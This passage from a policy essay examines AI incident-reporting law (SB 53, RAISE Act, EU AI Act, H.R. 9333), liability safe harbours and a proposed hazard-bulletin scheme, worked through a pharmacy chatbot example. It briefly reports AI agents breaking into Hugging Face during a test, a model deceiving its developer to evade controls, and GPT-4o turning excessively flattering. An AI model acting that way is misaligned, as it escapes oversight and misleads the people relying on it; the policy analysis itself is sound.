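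How much such a rule protects a company depends on what "arising from" means. A company might face a claim because its report revealed a customer's confidential data. A safe harbour could block that claim without affecting anyone the AI system had injured. If it also blocked claims for injuries described in the report, it would be an amnesty that let a company avoid paying for those injuries by reporting them first.

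The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closer to the narrower kind. It protects companies when they monitor their systems for attacks and share technical details of threats, but it does not generally excuse them for failing to protect their customers. The Express Tribune reported in November 2026 that the law was due to expire the following month.

The White House has moved towards shielding companies from regulators when they report incidents. On 12 November, members of President Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage companies that run banks, power grids and other critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory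 flexibility to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith.

Accounts differ on who would benefit. The newsletter describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, while LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes leniency for AI companies whose own models carry out attacks. This matters because a hospital that reports a break-in is a victim, while the developer of the model that broke in may have been careless. Only a month earlier, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) had described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

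The two policies can coexist if only regulators offer leniency. A federal agency can decide not to fine a company that reports, but ordinarily it cannot cancel an injured person's claim under state negligence law. Only a legislature could do that on a large scale. The agencies' leniency would remove only part of the fear that McGregor and Ramakrishnan describe, because injured people could still sue and their lawyers could obtain the report.

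Some senators have proposed a law to limit technology companies' liability and the states' power to act against them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, opposes it in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, because AI is making threats to data security worse. The objection is strong where protection is unconditional, since a company that owes nothing for a break-in has less reason to prevent the next one. A safe harbour for reporting should therefore not give companies full immunity for break-ins.

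The best-supported protection is relief from regulatory penalties for prompt, honest reports of inadvertent failures. Aviation has used it for fifty years, and it leaves injured people's legal claims intact. Keeping reports out of private lawsuits needs stronger justification. This is easiest to justify for a company's own analysis of what went wrong, as long as conversation logs, complaints and test results that exist for other reasons can still be used as evidence. Even then, a court might not see the clearest proof that a company knew of a danger and did nothing.

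Legal protection for those who report also has to keep the warning itself public. If a developer told a federal agency in confidence about a fault in its model, and the agency kept the report secret, the pharmacy chain would have no more notice than surgeons had of the hidden stapler reports. NASA avoids this by publishing what happened and withholding who reported it. Developers would be difficult to keep anonymous this way, because there are so few that a description of the model often identifies the company. Deployers would be much easier. A report could include the model, its version and the two drugs it wrongly labeled as safe together, without identifying which of several thousand pharmacies sent it.

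## How AI incident reports could be designed to give fair notice

An anonymous warning still has to reach someone who can use it. Most AI reporting rules that legislators have passed or proposed are meant to tell a government about the worst failures, so a clinic or pharmacy that runs the same model as the reporting company would usually not be notified.

### What the present rules require

California's SB 53 requires companies that train the most powerful AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the term covers four kinds of event. The pharmacy customer's internal bleeding is not one of them. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, if someone dies or is injured as a result. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk. The third is loss of control of a model,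 if this causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The most publicised failures of 2026 may not fit either. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no case of a model breaking out of a test had clearly met the threshold. In one such case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said this fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, use essentially the same definition with a shorter deadline. An earlier version of New York's law would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

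One of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

The other duty covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some AI used in medical devices or hiring. Their makers must report serious incidents, and a deployer that discovers one must tell the maker and the authorities. This duty is not yet a practical concern for most companies. An amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

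The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. In October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents, but may also apply to deployers. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. That definition probably doesn't cover a chatbot's wrong answer about painkillers.

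Two bills in Congress would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), or H.R. 9333, would have NIST run a voluntary reporting programme with a national database. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require AI companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS. The department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours.

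| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | What other deployers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois), from 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | Nothing directly, since reports go to the state |
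| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Nothing routinely |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Makers, with a duty on deployers to tell them | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Nothing directly, since reports go to authorities |
| Federal guidance, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test advanced agents, and perhaps deployers | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds | Whatever a company chooses to publish |
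| H.R. 9333 (bill) | Volunteers | Flaws, whether or not they caused harm | None | Possibly entries in a national database |

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that rules for reporting cyberattacks should be tied to the public purposes they serve. These AI rules inform officials reasonably well but do little for other deployers. A report that only an authority can read gives nobody else constructive notice, however promptly the developer sent it. The FDA's hidden stapler reports had the same defect.

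### What a report should contain

A deployer reading about someone else's failure wants to know whether its own system could fail the same way, how likely that is and what to do about it. Courts consider much the same questions when they decide whether a deployer had notice. Several published proposals address some of these questions, but none was written mainly to settle what a deployer should have known.

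The hardest information to obtain is exposure, or how much a system is used. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), McGregor said that customers trust aviation because the government knows how safe flying is per mile. Sidhu and colleagues' template for AI incident reports includes the number of users affected, but not the number who used the system without trouble. A single clinic often can't supply a useful total, so it would make more sense for the supplier to give the database monthly totals for each version and broad type of use, and for the clinic to report only what went wrong.

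Every report also needs to identify the system precisely, and a model's name is not enough. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 without changing its name and found that the model had become excessively flattering. A month later, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a political topic in unrelated conversations because someone had altered its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Unlike the GPT-4o fault, this one was in the instructions rather than the model, so another company using Grok's underlying model with its own instructions would have had little to learn from it.

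Incident reports should also cover the tools an AI system uses. In one of Ezell and colleagues' examples, a customer service agent normally looks up a person's past orders before giving advice. If the agent has made too many requests, the order system stops responding and the agent gives only generic advice. If the pharmacy's chatbot had failed because its drug-interaction software was offline, a report that attributed the failure to the language model would lead other deployers to look for the fault in the wrong component.

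Full records of what an agent did can contain private messages or browsing history. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep for investigators who ask for it. A public report could list the model, version, tools and relevant instructions, while the company keeps the customer's conversation. GovAI similarly recommends specifying which data developers must preserve.

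Sidhu and colleagues suggest giving each first report a number that later reports about the same event can cite, so that three newspaper articles about one injury aren't counted as three injuries. Similarly, CISA revised its cyberattack reporting form in November 2026, partly to help analysts spot attacks that might be linked, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*. For AI, a second number for the suspected fault would help. If the same fault in an AI scribe injured two patients, the reports would have different event numbers and the same fault number, so a reader could see that the fault recurs and how many people it has hurt.

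The description of the failure will matter most in court. "Chatbot told a user that two interacting medicines were safe together" has about the right level of detail, because a pharmacist reading it would know what to test. A standard list of such descriptions, written before anyone sues, would leave each side less room to choose a broader or narrower wording to suit its case. H.R. 9333 would have NIST bring industry, researchers and civil society together to agree on definitions and categories. The list would need regular revision. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme designed before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other".

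Near misses should count too. A pharmacist who catches a wrong dose learns as much about the scribe as one who reads about a death, and catches are far more common than deaths. Hoefer argues that close calls can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw without requiring that anyone was harmed, so it would cover near misses.

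AI governance groups disagree over whether reporting near misses should be compulsory. GovAI would extend the mandatory rules for the most advanced developers to include them. The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed compulsory reports for events such as deaths and voluntary ones for near misses, according to Bloomberg Government. The second approach suits deployers better, because a pharmacy that had to report all of its chatbot's wrong answers might stop looking for them.

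An incident report should score the severity of what happened and, separately, of what could easily have happened. If a chatbot wrongly approves a dangerous combination of pills and the customer never takes them, the first score is zero and the second is high. The October guidance recommends that organisations set criteria for scoring severity, but leaves the scores themselves to future work.

A report should give the dates when the failure happened, when someone noticed it and when others could first read about it, because a company may detect a failure months late, as Anthropic did with the false police tip. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, which is sensible because a court may later rely on the dates.

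Finally, somebody should update each report with what fixed the problem. The FDA did not routinely do this for medical devices in the 1990s, which is partly why nobody can tell how much its reports helped. GovAI wants developers to make plans for fixing failures, with follow-up to check that they carry them out. Failed fixes are worth recording too, so that other clinics don't rely on them.

Developers cannot supply all the information that incident reports need. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers can't easily see what happens to a model after they release it for anyone to download. They argue that reporting should cover the whole chain of companies involved in a deployment. It is still unsettled who should report what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and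 users as a subject for future work.

### Hazard bulletins that start the clock

Even with better reports, the pharmacy chain would still have thousands to read. A fairer design would have two steps. First, anyone could search the raw reports, but the law would treat them as leads for investigators, and ordinary deployers would not normally have to read them. Second, an expert body would merge duplicates, obtain exposure figures, question the developer and test the system. If the hazard looked real, it would publish a short, dated bulletin stating the affected versions and uses, the evidence, the severity and the precautions. Deployers would be expected to know about the hazard from then on, and to act on it by a set date.

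This design is an inference from the court cases and the drug and device studies. None of the proposals above recommends it in this form, and no court has adopted it for AI. But its parts are familiar from the government booklet on noise in English law and the FDA's short list of potential drug signals. A bulletin would not bind a court unless a statute required it, but a court could give it the weight that English judges gave the booklet.

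The expert body need not be a new AI regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks a reporting system uncovers. A national office could find the pattern, do the testing and pass the result to the bodies that pharmacists, doctors or lawyers already listen to. Warnings from those bodies would carry the most weight under *Roe*.

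The closest working model comes from software security. In November 2021 CISA began publishing a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers are already using. A flaw goes on the list only if it has a standard identifying number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. Each entry has a repair deadline. CISA's original order generally gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws and six months to fix older ones. Other organisations can use the list but don't have to meet its deadlines.

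H.R. 9333 follows a different model. The Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* compares the proposed programme to the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs and which aims to list every publicly known software flaw. About 40,000 new flaws were published in 2024, while CISA added fewer than 200 to its catalogue. A small company could keep up with the catalogue, but not with the database. An AI flaw database would be very useful to the people writing bulletins, but it would be a poor basis for deciding what a pharmacy should have known.

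Some evidence suggests that the catalogue speeds up repairs. In 2024 Bitsight, a company that scans organisations' internet-facing systems, reported that the median listed flaw took 174 days to fix, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Much of that gap may be unrelated to the catalogue, because people hurry to fix flaws that attackers are using whether or not CISA lists them. Bitsight also found that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines. This is better evidence that a binding deadline helps, since everyone could see the same list, though federal agencies differ from other organisations in many ways. The median repair time for listed flaws was still months longer than CISA wanted.

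AI hazards are also harder to tie to a version than software flaws, which a version of a program either contains or does not. An update usually removes a software flaw, but it may only reduce how often an AI model gives a dangerous answer, for example from 3% of the time to 1%. A bulletin that listed only version numbers would therefore be of limited use. Bulletins should also describe a test that deployers can run on their own systems, with their own instructions and tools in place.

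### A worked example

Suppose the pharmacy chain from the opening example rents its model from a developer that supplies many other retailers. A small independent pharmacy uses the same model. The dates and figures in this example are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | A retailer reports that its chatbot called a dangerous pair of medicines safe. Nobody was hurt. |
| 12 March | A hospital pharmacist reports a patient with internal bleeding after similar advice from another retailer's chatbot. |
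| 15 March | A reader submits a news article about the same patient, and the expert body merges it with the second report. |
| 2 April | The body finishes testing the model on 1,000 questions about dangerous pairs. It wrongly approves 30. |
| 6 April | The body issues a bulletin. |
| 9 April | Large deployers should have blocked such questions or arranged for a pharmacist to check the answers. |
| 20 April | Small deployers should have done the same. |

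The three submissions describe two events, one of them a near miss, and cannot show how common the fault is. The test shows that the model approves 3% of dangerous pairs. Suppose the developer's usage figures suggest that one in 100 questions about combining medicines concerns such a pair. A million questions would then include 10,000 dangerous pairs, and the model would wrongly approve 300 of them. If one in 300 of those answers leads to a serious injury, there would be one such injury per million questions. The injury rate is the weakest assumption because nobody knows how many customers follow the advice, and the bulletin should include that caveat.

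The chain's chatbot answers 50,000 such questions a year, so its yearly chance of causing a serious injury is 1 in 20. At $2 million an injury, the expected loss is $100,000, which justifies spending $40,000 on the pharmacist's check. The independent pharmacy's chatbot answers 1,000 a year, for an expected loss of $2,000. The pharmacy would never be required to spend $40,000 on a check, but it can take an afternoon to set the chatbot to block the questions and give customers the pharmacist's phone number, so that they still ask somebody.

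The small pharmacy has 11 more days than the chain. During those days its chatbot would answer about 30 more questions, adding $60 to the expected cost of injuries. The same delay at the chain would add about $3,000. But the smaller total doesn't make the extra time fair to the small pharmacy's customers, who face the same risk per question as the chain's. The better justification is that a shop with four employees may take longer to see the bulletin and find someone who can change the chatbot. If the supplier can block the questions for every business it supplies at once, the small pharmacy should not get a later date. English law might not recognise a later date anyway, since in *Baker* the smallest employer got the same date as other average employers.

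Suppose the chatbot injures one of the chain's customers. If this happens on 20 March, she is in roughly the same position as the customer in the original example and has to rely on public reports that the chain had not read. If it happens on 12 April, her case is strong, because the chain has received a specific warning and missed its deadline. A customer of the independent pharmacy injured that day would have a weaker case, but one injured on 25 April would have a strong case too.

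A company that knows more cannot use the dates as an excuse. If the chain's staff had found the same mistake in its own logs on 10 March, the chain would have had actual notice then and would have had to act without waiting for the bulletin. The dates also do not delay precautions that were already due, such as the $1,000 warning above the chat window.

### Where the design could fail

People who receive too many alerts stop reading them. Sidhu and colleagues, writing about companies' internal monitoring, recommend ranking alerts and merging duplicates, but never filtering out severe alerts or new kinds of failure. Bulletins could follow the same rule. H.R. 9333 would have NIST consider making its database machine-readable. If bulletins were also machine-readable, a deployer's software could compare each one with a list of the deployer's models and their uses, so that a law firm wouldn't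 see warnings about drug interactions. Limiting the number of bulletins would also make notice fairer, because a court can reasonably assume that a pharmacy read four bulletins about pharmacy chatbots in a year, but not 400.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and collect information nobody needs. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. His objection is strong against making every shop fill in a long technical form, but weaker against making it read a one-page bulletin. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. For a small deployer, the most useful version would be a form the supplier has already filled in with the model, version and tools, so that the owner only has to describe what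 happened. Suppliers should also have to forward bulletins unedited, because a company selling a chatbot may be tempted to soften a warning about it.

Slow agencies are a more serious problem. The FDA took more than a year to warn the public about infections from duodenoscopes. In early 2024 NIST developed a backlog of thousands of unanalysed entries in its vulnerability database. An agency that depends on AI companies for information, or whose staff hope to work for them, may also be reluctant to embarrass them. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on conflicts of interest.

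Publishing the raw reports is probably the best safeguard, since outsiders can then see when the first one arrived and ask why no one acted. The expert body could also have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days after a serious report, to issue a bulletin, explain why it will not, or say what it is still investigating. But a hasty bulletin could make pharmacies switch off a service that was doing more good than harm, as may have happened with the warnings about antidepressants. Letting the body issue a provisional bulletin that calls only for precautions that take little money or effort would reduce the harm from mistakes.

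The hardest objection to answer is that companies will treat an agency's silence as permission. In *Baker*, the majority of the UK Supreme Court let average employers rely on an official noise limit for years, and Tesla could point to a closed federal investigation. If courts came to expect a bulletin before finding that a company had notice, the first victims of every new fault would lose their cases, which is Bird's "one free assault" again. A slow agency would leave many more people in that position, because more would be hurt before the bulletin came out.

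A statute could reduce this danger by stating that the absence of a bulletin is no defence. Complaints, internal logs, direct warnings from a supplier and well-publicised failures would still count as notice. A raw report could also count as notice to a company that had read it or had enough expertise that it should have. Judges would probably still give a company some credit for following the bulletins. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that a company that learns from reported incidents and makes improvements has documented evidence of due diligence. Giving credit is reasonable if the company also tested its own system. A pharmacy that read every bulletin but never asked its chatbot about common drug combinations would deserve much less credit.
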